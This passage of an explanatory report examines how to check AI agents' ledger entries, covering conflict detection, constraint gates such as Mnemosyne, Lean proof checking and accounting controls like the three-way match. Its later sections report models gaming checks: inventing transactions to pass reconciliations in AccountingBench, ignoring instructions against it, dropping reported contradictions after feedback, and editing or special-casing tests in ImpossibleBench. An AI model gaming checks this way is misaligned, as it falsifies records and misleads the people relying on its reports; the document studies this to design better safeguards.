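| Every entry's supplier exists | Add an entry | Yes |
| Every entry's supplier exists | Delete a supplier | No |
| The total equals the sum of the entries | Add an entry and update the total | Yes |

On TPC-C, a standard database benchmark that imitates a wholesaler, ten of the twelve rules passed. The two that failed require sequential order numbers. Bailis and colleagues gave each order a temporary ID and assigned the real number only at the last moment, on a single server. Their prototype processed 12.7 million new orders per second on 200 servers.

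The invented company doesn't need such speed. Its 10,000 entries a day arrive about nine seconds apart on average, so it can merge them one at a time. The analysis is still useful because it identifies the rules the company must test again on the merged ledger, such as "no invoice number appears twice", for which a pass on the agent's branch proves very little. However, the analysis covers only the rules somebody has supplied.

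### When an agent acts long after it read

Database transactions often finish within milliseconds, but an agent may read some data, propose a payment and then wait two days for approval. Much of what it read may have changed by then. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, distinguish version conflicts from decision conflicts. A version conflict occurs when data the agent read has since changed. It is also a decision conflict if the change removes the reason for the agent's proposal.

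Their example is a refund of 80 pounds. The agent has read that the order arrived, that the product was defective, that nobody has refunded it yet, and that the agent may approve refunds of up to 100 pounds. While the refund awaits approval, one of five things happens:

| Change | Is the refund still justified? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Yes, but the name on the proposal is out of date | Refresh: update the name and continue |
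| The limit falls from 100 to 90 | Yes, 80 is still within it | Keep |
| Somebody corrects the record to say that the product had no defect | No, though the customer may have another claim | Replan: the agent reconsiders |
| The limit falls from 100 to 50 | No, the agent lacks the authority | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | No, the customer would get the money twice | Block |

All five are version conflicts, but only the last three are decision conflicts. The prototype, ATR, tells them apart with conditions that a developer has written as small programs, such as "the amount does not exceed the current limit". It stores links from each piece of data to the conditions that use it. Just before the refund, it reads the current data, finds what has changed and reruns only the conditions linked to those changes. If several fail, the most severe outcome applies.

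Lyu and colleagues tested ATR in 210,000 executions, which repeated only 15 distinct cases. The team wrote five changes for each of three jobs (refunds, restarting cloud services and purchasing). The change was harmless in 84,000 executions and made the action wrong in the other 126,000. A system with no check carried out all 126,000 wrong actions. One that started over after every version change stopped them all but also made the agent redo all 84,000 harmless cases. ATR gave the intended outcome in every execution.

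This shows that the program follows its rules correctly, but not how it would perform in a real company, where the developers would not know all the possible changes in advance. A simpler program that rechecked every condition was also right every time. When the agent had read 4,093 items, ATR took 9.3 microseconds and the simpler program took 2,596. That is still under three thousandths of a second, so a company with a modest number of proposals could recheck everything and avoid maintaining the links.

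The most important assumption is that somebody has recorded every condition that matters and linked it to the right data. In another test, Lyu and colleagues randomly deleted the one link that would have revealed the problem. With 1%, 5% and 10% of these links missing, ATR let through 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of the wrong actions, so nearly every missing link led to a wrong action getting through. If developers know the conditions but are unsure which data affects them, they can link each condition to everything the agent read, but this won't help with a condition nobody thought of. The team did not test whether a model could extract the conditions from a written policy.

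An agent's instructions, policies and tools can also change during a long wait. In an example from *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (Mozafari, 2026), an agent gathers evidence about a vendor and pauses for approval, and the company publishes a stricter policy during the pause. One branch of the work continues under the old policy while another uses the new one. Each branch is internally consistent, but the combined report mixes recommendations made under two policies, a problem Mozafari calls merge skew. Mozafari proposes saving the versions that each branch used and refusing to merge branches whose versions clash.

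### The gap between check and commit

Even if ATR finds that every condition holds, another worker may issue the refund a moment later, just before the agent's own refund goes through. A conditional write closes this gap by making the database check the version and save the change in one indivisible step:

```
UPDATE orders SET refunded = true, version = 13
WHERE id = 731 AND version = 12;
```

If the other worker has already moved the order to version 13, the command changes nothing and ATR checks the conditions again. The payment should go out only after the command succeeds. Lyu and colleagues found that exactly one of the two updates went through in each of 7,000 races between two programs.

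The command protects only the record whose version it checks. The refund limit is stored in a separate policy record, so changing it does not alter the order's version. The team tested this by lowering the limit between the check and the write. The database accepted all 100 attempts when it compared only the order's version, and rejected all 100 when it also compared the policy's version. If the two records are in separate systems, the company needs a way to reserve or freeze the limit until the refund is complete. If it has none, Lyu and colleagues recommend blocking irreversible actions.

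### Changes that merge as text but break each other

Two changes can also contradict each other without touching the same record or the same line of code. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a program that looks up prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each price so that lookups are faster, and makes the existing update function clear the old copy. Another agent, working from the original code, adds a function that updates many prices at once directly in the database. Each version works on its own, and Git merges them without a conflict. But when someone uses the new function to lower a price from 100 to 80, the program may still show 100, because the new function doesn't clear the copy.

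Two agents can edit different records in a ledger, each correctly at the time, and still produce an error when their writes merge. Suppose one agent changes the unit for a cable from metres to rolls of 50 metres while another enters a delivery of 200 metres as "200". After the merge, the ledger shows the delivery as 200 rolls, which is 50 times the actual amount.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, measured how well two coding agents do when each gets its own request for the same codebase. In what they call contradictory tasks, both requests require changes to the same code that clash unless somebody designs a joint solution. In complementary tasks, the two parts must fit together, for example by agreeing on the format of the data they exchange. These are the shares of tasks on which the final code satisfied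 both requests, with Claude Opus 4.8:

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent gets both requests | 62% | 86% |
| The second agent starts from the first one's result | 54% | 77% |
| Both work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Both work at once, each knowing that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Both work at once and can exchange messages through a shared file | 20% | 63% |

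Better merging recovered little of the loss. On the contradictory tasks, the unaware agents succeeded 10% of the time if the system applied both sets of edits, 14% with Git, and 16% if a model also resolved the conflicts. Taking turns helped far more at about the same cost, although it becomes impractical if hundreds of agents have to wait for each other. Ledger agents would need to take turns only when they work on the same supplier or project.

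Mediratta and colleagues also examined why the agents failed when they worked at the same time. In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination of the two worked. Git reported a conflict in 98% of those cases, so someone would have noticed the problem. On complementary tasks, 53% of the failures merged cleanly but broke because the two halves used different names, function inputs or data formats. Git doesn't flag these mismatches, so the company has to rerun its tests on the merged result.

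It isn't clear how often such clashes happen in ordinary work. Xia and colleagues gave agents tasks from 417 pairs of real pull requests to Django, a web framework, and found only one clash in 834 runs. They then built tasks in which one change altered a function that the other relied on, and GPT-5.5's code clashed in 105 of 108 runs. The first rate is probably too low, because developers and reviewers may already have made the original pull requests compatible. The second comes from changes the team designed to break things.

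In the constructed tasks, telling the agent exactly what the other change had done prevented the clash in 82% of runs. Agents that work at the same time rarely have such a complete description. They can coordinate more simply by claiming each file before editing it. *AgentRoom* (2026), a shared workspace with such claims, had no semantic conflicts in its main test runs. The paper attributes this to the agents' explicit signals, not to the CRDT that stores their edits. File claims may work better than the messages in Mediratta's experiment because they keep a second agent away from the file, so the agents effectively take turns.

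### The pump invoice

None of these methods would stop the entry for 12 pumps. No other agent has written to that invoice, and nothing the agent read has changed, so ATR has no version conflict to examine.

If the warehouse had first recorded 12 pumps, and a clerk had corrected the record to 10 after the agent read it but before the merge, the agent's entry would contain the same false amount but would also be outdated. A condition linked to the delivery record would then catch it. In the actual case, the agent never opened the delivery record, so the system has no earlier version to compare with the current one.

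## Checking each record against written rules

The next safeguard after the conflict search is a constraint set, a list of executable rules that a proposal must satisfy before it merges. A program can apply these rules to all 10,000 daily entries, and it always gives the same answer for the same entry.

### From cheap rules to demanding ones

It makes sense to run the rules that need the fewest lookups first, so the program can reject a broken entry before running the rules that need more.

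| Type of rule | Example at the invented company | What the program reads |
|---|---|---|
| Types and required fields | The amount is a number, and the entry names a supplier | The entry |
| References | The supplier and the project exist | The records the entry points to |
| Allowed state changes | An invoice goes from "received" to "approved" to "paid" without skipping a step | The invoice's current state |
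| Limits and permissions | An agent needs a manager's approval above 10,000 dollars | The agent's current permissions |
| Rules across several records | The invoices for an order don't add up to more than the order | All related entries in the merged ledger |
| Comparison with past data | The amount is within the supplier's usual range | Months of earlier entries |

Ordinary databases enforce types, required fields and references with a line or two of setup. The other rules often need custom code, which can be well worth writing. For example, a rule that counted the customer's arrangements over the past 12 months would have stopped the car-insurance agent from granting a third.

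Comparison with past data differs from the other types of check because an unusual entry may be correct. This check is better suited to sending an entry to a clerk for review than to rejecting it.

### The pump invoice against the rules

Here are four rules for a stock purchase, in simplified form:

```
amount = quantity * unit_price
supplier.status = 'active'
count(other entries with this supplier and invoice number) = 0
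quantity <= order.quantity AND unit_price <= order.unit_price
```

The pump entry passes all four rules. Twelve times 400 is 4,800, the supplier is active, nobody has entered the invoice before, and the company did order 12 pumps at 400 dollars. The correct entry, for 10 pumps and 4,000 dollars, would also pass all four, so these rules can't be used to distinguish the two.

A statistical check does no better. A simple one measures how many standard deviations an amount lies from the supplier's average:

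$$z=\frac{\text{amount}-\text{average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose this supplier's invoices average 4,600 dollars with a standard deviation of 500, and the program flags any amount more than three standard deviations from the average. The false amount is 0.4 standard deviations above the average, and the true amount is 1.2 below it. Both pass, even though the false amount is closer to the average than the true one.

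The company might add a field for the delivered quantity and a fifth rule, `quantity <= delivered_quantity`. If the agent leaves the field empty, the entry may still pass. In SQL, the standard database language, comparing a number with an empty value gives "unknown", and a check constraint rejects a row only when the result is false. So the field also has to be required. Even then, the agent may copy 12 from the invoice, so the number should come from the warehouse's system.

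A constraint set needs a policy for cases its rules can't decide. *ATM* (Huang, 2026) describes a gate for coding agents that share files. If the gate's rules can't establish that two edits are compatible, it applies them one at a time, checks them in finer detail or blocks them. Blocking is also the safer default for a ledger, although every gap in the data then produces a false alarm.

### Mnemosyne

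Rules help only if agents can't bypass them. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) builds a system on this principle and calls the approach agentic transaction processing. Agents can only propose changes. A deterministic program, the admission gate, tests each proposal against the constraint set and accepts or rejects it. Accepted changes go into an append-only log, where nobody can edit or delete an earlier entry. The system computes the current state from the log, leaving out changes that a later entry has reversed or replaced.

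The introductory example is a family's Thanksgiving plan. The father's flight to Boston is late, so an agent reschedules the afternoon's drives. The new schedule is well formed, but it leaves out Grandma's pickup and uses the drive time from the old 3 pm plan, even though the drive now falls in rush hour. The gate rejects the first change because the schedule can't silently drop a commitment, and the second because the drive can't be done in the time allowed.

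The gate works in five steps:

1. It parses the proposal and checks which customer's data it belongs to. It also checks the proposal's idempotency key, which prevents a retry from taking effect twice, and its conflict scope, meaning the area in which it could clash with other proposals.
2. It reads the current state and the stored evidence, ignoring rejected and unfinished proposals.
3. It applies the constraint set. The rules cover allowed state changes, outdated assumptions, missing dependencies, and reversals that would leave later records without a basis. If the proposal is a repair, the evidence that triggered it must remain available.
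4. If proposals with overlapping scopes are incompatible, it handles them one at a time or rejects some. Stored obligations that wake up when something happens, such as a flight delay, may also only propose.
5. It adds an accepted change to the log and updates the current state in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, it saves the reason for the rejection.

By the authority-separation theorem, every change in the log satisfies the constraint set, however incompetent or dishonest the agents are, if three conditions hold. Agents can only submit proposals, the log grows only through the gate, and the gate accepts only changes that satisfy the constraint set in the current state. The proof is by induction. The log starts out valid, and each new entry has to pass the gate, so the log stays valid.

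Chang and Geng call the theorem deliberately simple. In practice, the hard part is making sure its assumptions hold. Chang and Geng tested that agents couldn't bypass the gate in their software, but did not formally prove that no other route to the log exists.

### Repairs that hide the problem

An agent that has to fix a failing software test can delete the test. Every later check then passes, but the bug remains. Mnemosyne has a rule against this, called evidence-preserving repair. A repair may remove the evidence that triggered it only if an executable check confirms that the repair solved the underlying problem. Otherwise the evidence must stay effective and searchable. If the gate can't establish either condition, it should reject the repair or refer it to a person.

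The same thing could happen in a ledger. Suppose a nightly report shows two more pumps in the accounts than in the warehouse, and an agent is assigned to clear the discrepancy. Deleting the warehouse's count or changing it to 12 would clear the discrepancy, but the rule blocks both. The agent could still propose correcting the ledger to 10 pumps, which removes the discrepancy by fixing its cause.

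This rule preserves evidence only after something has flagged a problem. Nothing had flagged the pump entry when the agent proposed it, so the rule had no evidence to preserve.

### What the tests show

Chang and Geng compared Mnemosyne with more permissive systems on nine safety benchmarks. The table gives the most permissive system's result on each benchmark.

| What the benchmark tests | Violations in the permissive system | Violations in Mnemosyne |
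|---|---|---|
| Agents that commit their own proposals | 35 | 0 |
| 80 simultaneous proposals for a limited resource | 48 | 0 |
| Repairs that destroy evidence | 20 | 0 |
| Stored obligations that change data directly | 16 | 0 |
| Reversed or replaced records that still appear current | 7 | 0 |
| Duplicate, outdated or malformed writes | 64 | 0 |
| Four complete planning cases | 3 | 0 |
| Proposers of differing quality | 37 | 0 |
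| Faults that ordinary workflow safeguards miss | 6 | 0 |

Mnemosyne also accepted the valid work, including all eight genuine repairs in the evidence benchmark. The constraint set had a rule against every violation tested, which makes the zeros less impressive. Chang and Geng read the results mainly as evidence that the gate is connected properly and that nothing bypassed it on these hazards.

They also tried the gate with Temporal, a workflow engine that companies already use. With conventional checks, Temporal committed one valid change and three faulty ones, but with the gate added it committed only the valid one. Four cases are too few to estimate a catch rate, but they show that a well-formed change can pass the usual checks and still be faulty.

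The gate reduced throughput by only 5.2% to 6.6% compared with saving the same changes without validation. It processed 10,000 simple operations, as many as the invented company's entries for a day, in about 18 seconds. Rules that search the whole ledger would take longer.

Two small pilots used live proposals from Claude, GPT and two versions of DeepSeek. In the first, the models submitted 40 plans before work began on a factory schedule, and no invalid change reached the log. In the second, the models submitted another 40 proposals after a disruption partway through the work, and the gate admitted 24 and rejected 16.

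One admitted proposal moved an unstarted operation off a broken machine and left the committed work alone. A rejected one would have changed two steps when the limit was one. The 16 rejections include more than bad repairs that the gate caught. Only four were explicit safety rejections, and in another case Claude itself refused an unsafe request to undo everything, which the log recorded as a rejection by the model.

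Neither pilot committed an "invalid" change, meaning one that breaks the constraint set. A separate program scored the pilots, but it read only the records that the gate had produced. The pilots therefore don't measure how often the gate catches plausible but wrong proposals. They don't measure its false alarm rate either, since that would require knowing which rejected repairs would have worked.

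### A guarantee relative to the rules

Chang and Geng state that the gate can't detect a hazard that its constraints don't cover. For example, it would have passed the impossible Thanksgiving schedule if nobody had supplied rush-hour drive times. They also leave open whether the facts in the system match the physical world.

The theorem guarantees only that the ledger will contain nothing that breaks the company's rules, and the pump entry breaks none. By definition, a rule check misses plausible but wrong records that break no rule, so a company can catch more of them only by adding rules.

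Chang and Geng distinguish their gate from ordinary input validation, which checks the quality of commands from a trusted program. Their gate determines whether an untrusted proposal should become a command at all. It also checks for problems that a test of one record can't detect, such as a repair that destroys evidence or a reversal that strands other records.

In Chang and Geng's own comparison of nine hazards, a conventional database like PostgreSQL catches duplicate records and references to missing records without extra work. It partly catches a third hazard, catches three more if developers write the rules themselves, and misses the other three. Chang and Geng accept that developers could add more checks to PostgreSQL. Their reply is convincing for repairs and reversals, where the danger is in how a change affects other records. For a new invoice, the gate does much the same job as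 a careful validator and misses the same kind of error.

### Where the rules come from

Chang and Geng say most of their rules need no custom code, in answer to the objection that somebody still has to write them all. The system derives some from information the application already has, such as a table of allowed state changes. Developers declare others as data, such as a list of required documents. Only a small minority are handwritten programs. In a ledger, though, that minority would include many of the important rules, such as the rule that the company pays only for goods that arrived.

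Domain experts who write rules may leave out exceptions that seem too obvious to mention. An accountant might write that no invoice may exceed its purchase order, without mentioning that the company accepts up to 5% extra on cable that the supplier cuts to length. The rule would then block correct invoices. Rules also go out of date when a contract or policy changes and nobody updates the code.

**Rules learned from data** can reveal patterns that nobody thought to write down. For example, a program might find that every invoice from a certain supplier belongs to the same project. But this may be a coincidence, or true only until the supplier gets a second project. Even if the future resembles the past, a pattern without exceptions in $n$ independent records could still have a true exception rate of up to about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For a pattern that held in all 300 entries checked,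 that is 1%, which could cause nearly 100 false alarms a day if the rule applied to every entry.

Learned rules can also preserve old mistakes. If agents have usually copied the quantity from the invoice, a program may learn that the entered quantity must equal the billed quantity. This rule would accept the false entry for 12 pumps and reject the correct one for 10.

Statistical checks are especially likely to stop rare but correct records. Suppose 100 of the company's 9,800 correct entries each day are unusual, such as an annual insurance premium or the first invoice from a new supplier. If a check stops 80 of these and 1% of the other 9,700, its overall false alarm rate is only 1.8%, but its rate for the unusual entries is 80%. Comparing the insurance premium with last year's premium instead of an ordinary month's bills would help, but a new supplier has no history to compare with.

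**Rules drafted by a model** are quick to produce from a policy manual, but the model may misread the manual. Suppose the manual allows two payment arrangements in any 12 months, and the model writes code that counts them from 1 January. A customer with arrangements in November and December can then get a third in January. The code runs without errors and looks reasonable but is wrong, just as an agent-written record can be. If the same model also writes the records, it may make the same mistake in both places.

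A new rule therefore needs checking before it takes effect. In Chang and Geng's design, nothing the system learns can weaken the constraint set without explicit approval. A company could also run a proposed rule on last year's entries to see how many correct ones it would have stopped. It should add deliberately wrong entries, such as a third arrangement in January, because past data may not contain the error the rule is meant to catch.

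### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a program can check almost everything against written rules. A proof is correct if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so checking it requires no information about the outside world. Lean, a programming language for proofs, has a small core program called the kernel that does this checking and rejects any invalid step an agent proposes.

In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive integers when $n$ is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, the agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean.

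The agents worked on a shared platform, Prove2Me, which stored each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent could therefore use another theorem's statement before anyone had proved it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning, which contains plenty of mistakes. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma (an intermediate statement), and another found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma. If nobody had noticed, the mistake would have wasted time, but Lean should not have accepted a proof of the lemma.

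The platform checked each theorem separately, using only the statements of the theorems its proof relied on, so in principle two theorems could each pass by relying on the other. The team therefore rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as a single project, which rules out circular proofs. The build would have failed if the final theorem had relied on an unproved placeholder or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently in another language, also accepted the whole proof.

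These extra checks matter because the software around a kernel can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, shows a tiny false proof that Lean appeared to accept. One of Lean's text functions gave different results in its logical definition and its compiled code. The false proof used both results to derive a contradiction, which makes any statement provable. The kernel was sound, and Lean's list of the axioms used showed an extra one, which revealed that the proof relied on compiled code. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. The proof by Claude's agents uses only the three standard axioms, so it does not depend on this trick.

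Proof checking can also expose errors in work that people have relied on for years. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and found 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves the theorem by a different route.

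### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what people had in mind. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people can easily check the meaning because the statement fits on one line. A comparison tool also confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a reference file, which used only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library.

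The intermediate theorems need more care. Several are restricted versions of famous results by Ribet, Mazur and others, because the proof needed only special cases. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. If somebody added one to a library as "Ribet's theorem", its proof would be valid, but the name would refer to a more general theorem than the one proved.

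The classification is harder to check because its statement depends on definitions of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups. A reviewer should look especially for definitions that are too broad. If one accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial to prove and uninformative. A definition that described the wrong group and left the right one off the list would make the theorem false, so Lean should accept no proof of it.

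People can review a formal statement before anyone proves it. For example, *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups without proofs. People can also test the definitions by proving known facts about the groups they describe. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) does this for eight of the infinite families and 15 of the exceptional groups, proving each group's size and that the group is simple. Two of these families contain different groups of the same size, so Höhn distinguishes those groups by counting the classes of elements that undo themselves when applied twice.

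## Comparing records with independent evidence: what accounting controls catch

Unlike a mathematical proof, a ledger entry doesn't contain everything a program needs to check it. If an entry says that 12 pumps arrived, somebody has to count the pumps to confirm it. Accountants have long dealt with this by comparing the ledger with independent evidence, which is information about the same fact that the writer of the entry neither produced nor could influence. The evidence is much more independent in some of their controls than in others.

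### Double entry and control totals

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction changes at least two accounts, and the two sides must add up to the same amount. This keeps the following equation true, where equity is the owners' share of the company:

$$\text{assets}=\text{liabilities}+\text{equity}$$

The method catches one-sided entries and copying mistakes. If a clerk writes 4,800 in one account and 4,080 in the other, the totals will differ by 720. Swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9, so an experienced bookkeeper who sees a difference of 720 will look for swapped digits.

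The pump entry passes because it raises assets and liabilities equally, and it would also pass if the amount were $4,000 or $48 million. Accounting software often fills in both sides from a single number, so the control is then comparing that number with itself.

A control total catches records that get lost, duplicated or altered on the way into the ledger. Before the agents start, a program counts the day's invoices and adds up their amounts. When they finish, it compares both figures with the count and total of the new entries. If an agent skips an invoice, the entry count will be one short. The pump entry passes again, because the invoice and the entry both show $4,800.

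### Evidence from the bank and the supplier

In a bank reconciliation, a clerk compares the company's cash account with the bank's statement. Some differences are harmless, such as a cheque that the supplier hasn't cashed yet. Others may reveal a missing payment, a duplicate or a wrong amount. The bank's records are independent of the agent, but they cover only money that has moved. When the pump entry merges, there is no payment to compare it with, and after the company pays 4,800 dollars, the ledger and the statement agree on the wrong amount.

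The company can also ask the supplier how much the company owes. This is called confirmation, and auditors use it to find debts that the ledger omits or misstates. They contact the other party directly so that the company's staff can't alter the reply. But the pump supplier billed for 12 pumps and will presumably confirm a debt of 4,800 dollars. The supplier is independent of the agent, but its answer and the agent's entry come from the same faulty invoice.

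### The three-way match

The three-way match compares the purchase order, the record of what arrived and the invoice. In its simplest form, it limits the entry to the smallest of the three quantities, which for the pumps are 12, 10 and 12:

$$\min(12,\ 10,\ 12)\times 400 = 4{,}000$$

The entry for 4,800 dollars exceeds this limit, so the match stops it. A clerk should then find out what happened to the other two pumps, which may be on another truck.

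*Title 7* (1995), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists matching received goods with the order among the essential controls on payments. It allows an agency to pay without an invoice if adequate controls are in place. Receipt of the goods matters more than the invoice here because it is evidence that the supplier earned the money.

The match works only if the receipt is a real count. A delivery note that comes with the box is the supplier's own document, and it may list 12 for the same reason the invoice does. If a warehouse worker copies that number without opening the box, or an agent reads it from a photograph, all three documents will match and the entry will merge even if the number is wrong. Companies can guard against this by hiding the ordered quantity from the person who counts.

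Matching also produces many false alarms. O'Reilly's *Automate Three-Way Matching* describes manual matching as slow and warns of a "startling number of exceptions". Suppose 4,000 of the invented company's 9,800 correct entries a day are for goods, and 3% of them, or 120, fail the match because of late paperwork, part deliveries or different units. Suppose also that 40 of the 110 plausible but wrong entries overstate a quantity or price, and the match stops 36 of them. The match would then catch about a third of the plausible but wrong entries, and 23% of the 156 entries it stopped would be wrong. Ignoring differences below 20 dollars would reduce the false alarms but let through any overcharge below that limit.

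### Suspense accounts

The three-way match finds a difference of 800 dollars but doesn't explain it. A suspense account temporarily holds such amounts. The clerk can add 4,000 dollars to stock, 800 to suspense and 4,800 to debts, and block payment of the disputed 800. The ledger balances, and anyone who reads it can see that 800 dollars is unexplained. If the missing pumps arrive, the clerk moves the 800 to stock. If the supplier corrects the bill, the clerk removes the 800 from both suspense and debts.

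### The right amount in the wrong account

Now suppose all 12 pumps arrived and the company owes 4,800 dollars, but the agent records the pumps as repair costs instead of stock. The company's profit for the month will be 4,800 dollars too low. The table compares this mistake with the original false entry and with the correct entry for 10 pumps.

| Control | False entry: 12 pumps, though 10 arrived | Correct entry: 10 pumps | Wrong account: 12 arrived, entered as repairs |
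|---|---|---|---|
| Double entry | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Control total from the invoices | Passes | Fails by 800 dollars | Passes |
| Bank reconciliation after payment | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Supplier's confirmation | Passes | Fails by 800 dollars | Passes |
| Three-way match | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The three-way match doesn't catch a purchase recorded in the wrong account because it compares only quantities and prices. A stock count would eventually reveal 12 pumps that the ledger doesn't list. But if the agent confuses two kinds of expense, such as web hosting and office software, there is no stock to count. The best evidence is then probably the buyer's reason for the purchase. If the buyer enters an account code on the order before the invoice arrives, the match can also compare that code with the agent's.

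This type of error is common. Digits, an accounting software company, tested general-purpose models on transactions from more than 100 small businesses and found that the best setup put 87% in the right category. Digits sells a competing system, for which it reports 97.8%. The models it tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the newest.

The two failures in the middle column are false alarms, because the control total and the supplier's confirmation both rely on the invoice, which is wrong. An agent told to make every control pass could do so by replacing the correct 4,000 dollars with the false 4,800, if nobody ran the three-way match.

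### FinBalance

AI models can also look for contradictions between documents. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 710 synthetic bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other business documents. People wrote the business scenarios and accounting policies, and a program combined them into bundles and calculated the correct answers. A certified accountant reviewed a smaller set of 143 bundles and rejected none.

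The documents are consistent in 480 of the 710 bundles. For these, the model must write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce a final balance sheet. Each of the other 230 bundles contains one of 23 kinds of planted contradiction, with ten bundles per kind. For those, the model should name the contradiction and leave the entries and balance sheet empty.

The table shows how many of the 480 balance sheets were exactly right. For the last column, a program calculated each balance sheet from the model's entries instead of using the model's own balance sheet.

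| Model | Version date | Model's own balance sheet | Recalculated from its entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | April 2026 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 23.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | Not given | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | July 2025 | 1.3% | 30.2% |

GPT-5 ran with low reasoning effort and the others ran without reasoning. None of them is among the strongest models today, so current agents would probably score higher, as they do on APEX-Accounting. The gap between the columns is also easy to fix by having the ledger calculate the totals and never accepting them from an agent.

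Wrong citations are harder to deal with. On the smaller set, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the correct accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. A prompt that stressed citations lowered this rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points, so the model seems to have had trouble picking the right documents from among similar ones. A matching program should therefore look up the delivery record by order number instead of relying on the agent's link to it.

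The models detected a contradiction in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts (80%) and classified it correctly in 994 (72%). In one bundle, for example, a customer's tax exemption certificate had expired but the invoice still charged no tax. The models correctly identified 98% of the bank statements whose closing balance didn't fit the listed transactions, but only 23% of the unsupported claims to recover tax. They identified 60% of the invoices whose subtotal, tax and total didn't add up. A one-line rule would catch all of these invoice errors once the numbers are in the right fields.

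These rates come only from the contradictory bundles, so they don't include false alarms on the 480 consistent ones. Each model also received the conflicting documents. The pump agent never opened the delivery record, so even the best contradiction detector, given only the documents the agent had opened, could not have caught a conflict with that record.

Noticing an error is easier than locating it. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on financial statements together with the underlying transactions. Both models recognized every statement that contained a single error, but GPT-4 found the wrong line only 74% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 42%. An agent that knows the books are wrong but not where may well change a correct entry.

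### Feedback that discourages reporting a problem

Tumpati and colleagues also let three models revise their work once after an automated check. A program posted each model's entries to a ledger, compared the result with the model's balance sheet and reported the differences without revealing the correct answer. For example, it might tell a model that it had submitted current assets of 48,500 dollars but that its entries implied 51,300.

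The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the share of contradictions the models identified fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller set has only 23 contradictory bundles, so these are net losses of 3, 4 and 12 bundles, and the first is too small to be statistically significant. A second round of feedback increased Gemini's net loss to 5 bundles.

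According to Tumpati and colleagues, the feedback focuses the model on the differences in its numbers when it should be reconsidering the documents. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that missed a contradiction in its first draft would have missed it without feedback too. With feedback, the models must also have failed to report some contradictions that they had identified without it. The resulting balance sheet agrees with its entries even though the documents behind them contradict each other.

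### AccountingBench

Something similar happened in AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the company Penrose. Models kept a real software company's books for a year, closing them each month. They could query the data, run Python code and look up eight months of earlier transactions. Before closing a month, they had to reconcile the ledger with outside records such as bank statements.

Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes the experiment's results. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of those human accountants calculated. Later, the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

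Members of the Penrose team explained the decline in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage. At first the models could follow the pattern of earlier transactions and start from correct balances. Once mistakes had built up, a model might find that its opening bank balance differed from the statement by more than $100,000. It would then do nothing or make a superficial attempt to fix it, which made the next month even harder to reconcile. Giving the models a fresh context each month didn't prevent this.

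The models still passed the reconciliation checks, in some cases by inventing transactions or using unrelated ones to make up the difference. One model wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". The team added explicit instructions against this, which helped at first, but the models eventually ignored them.

In AccountingBench, the models could write the same records that the check added up, so they could pass either by finding the mistake or by inventing an entry to make the totals match. Human bookkeepers also invent entries like this, and call the amount a plug. The benchmark's leaders were Claude 4 and Grok 4, so it is out of date as a measure of ability, but the weakness in the control doesn't depend on the model's age.

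### When a check becomes a target

Experiments with programming agents show how often this happens when honest work can't pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed software tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. The agents were told to follow the instructions, so any that passed the tests must have cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks in large codebases. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer.

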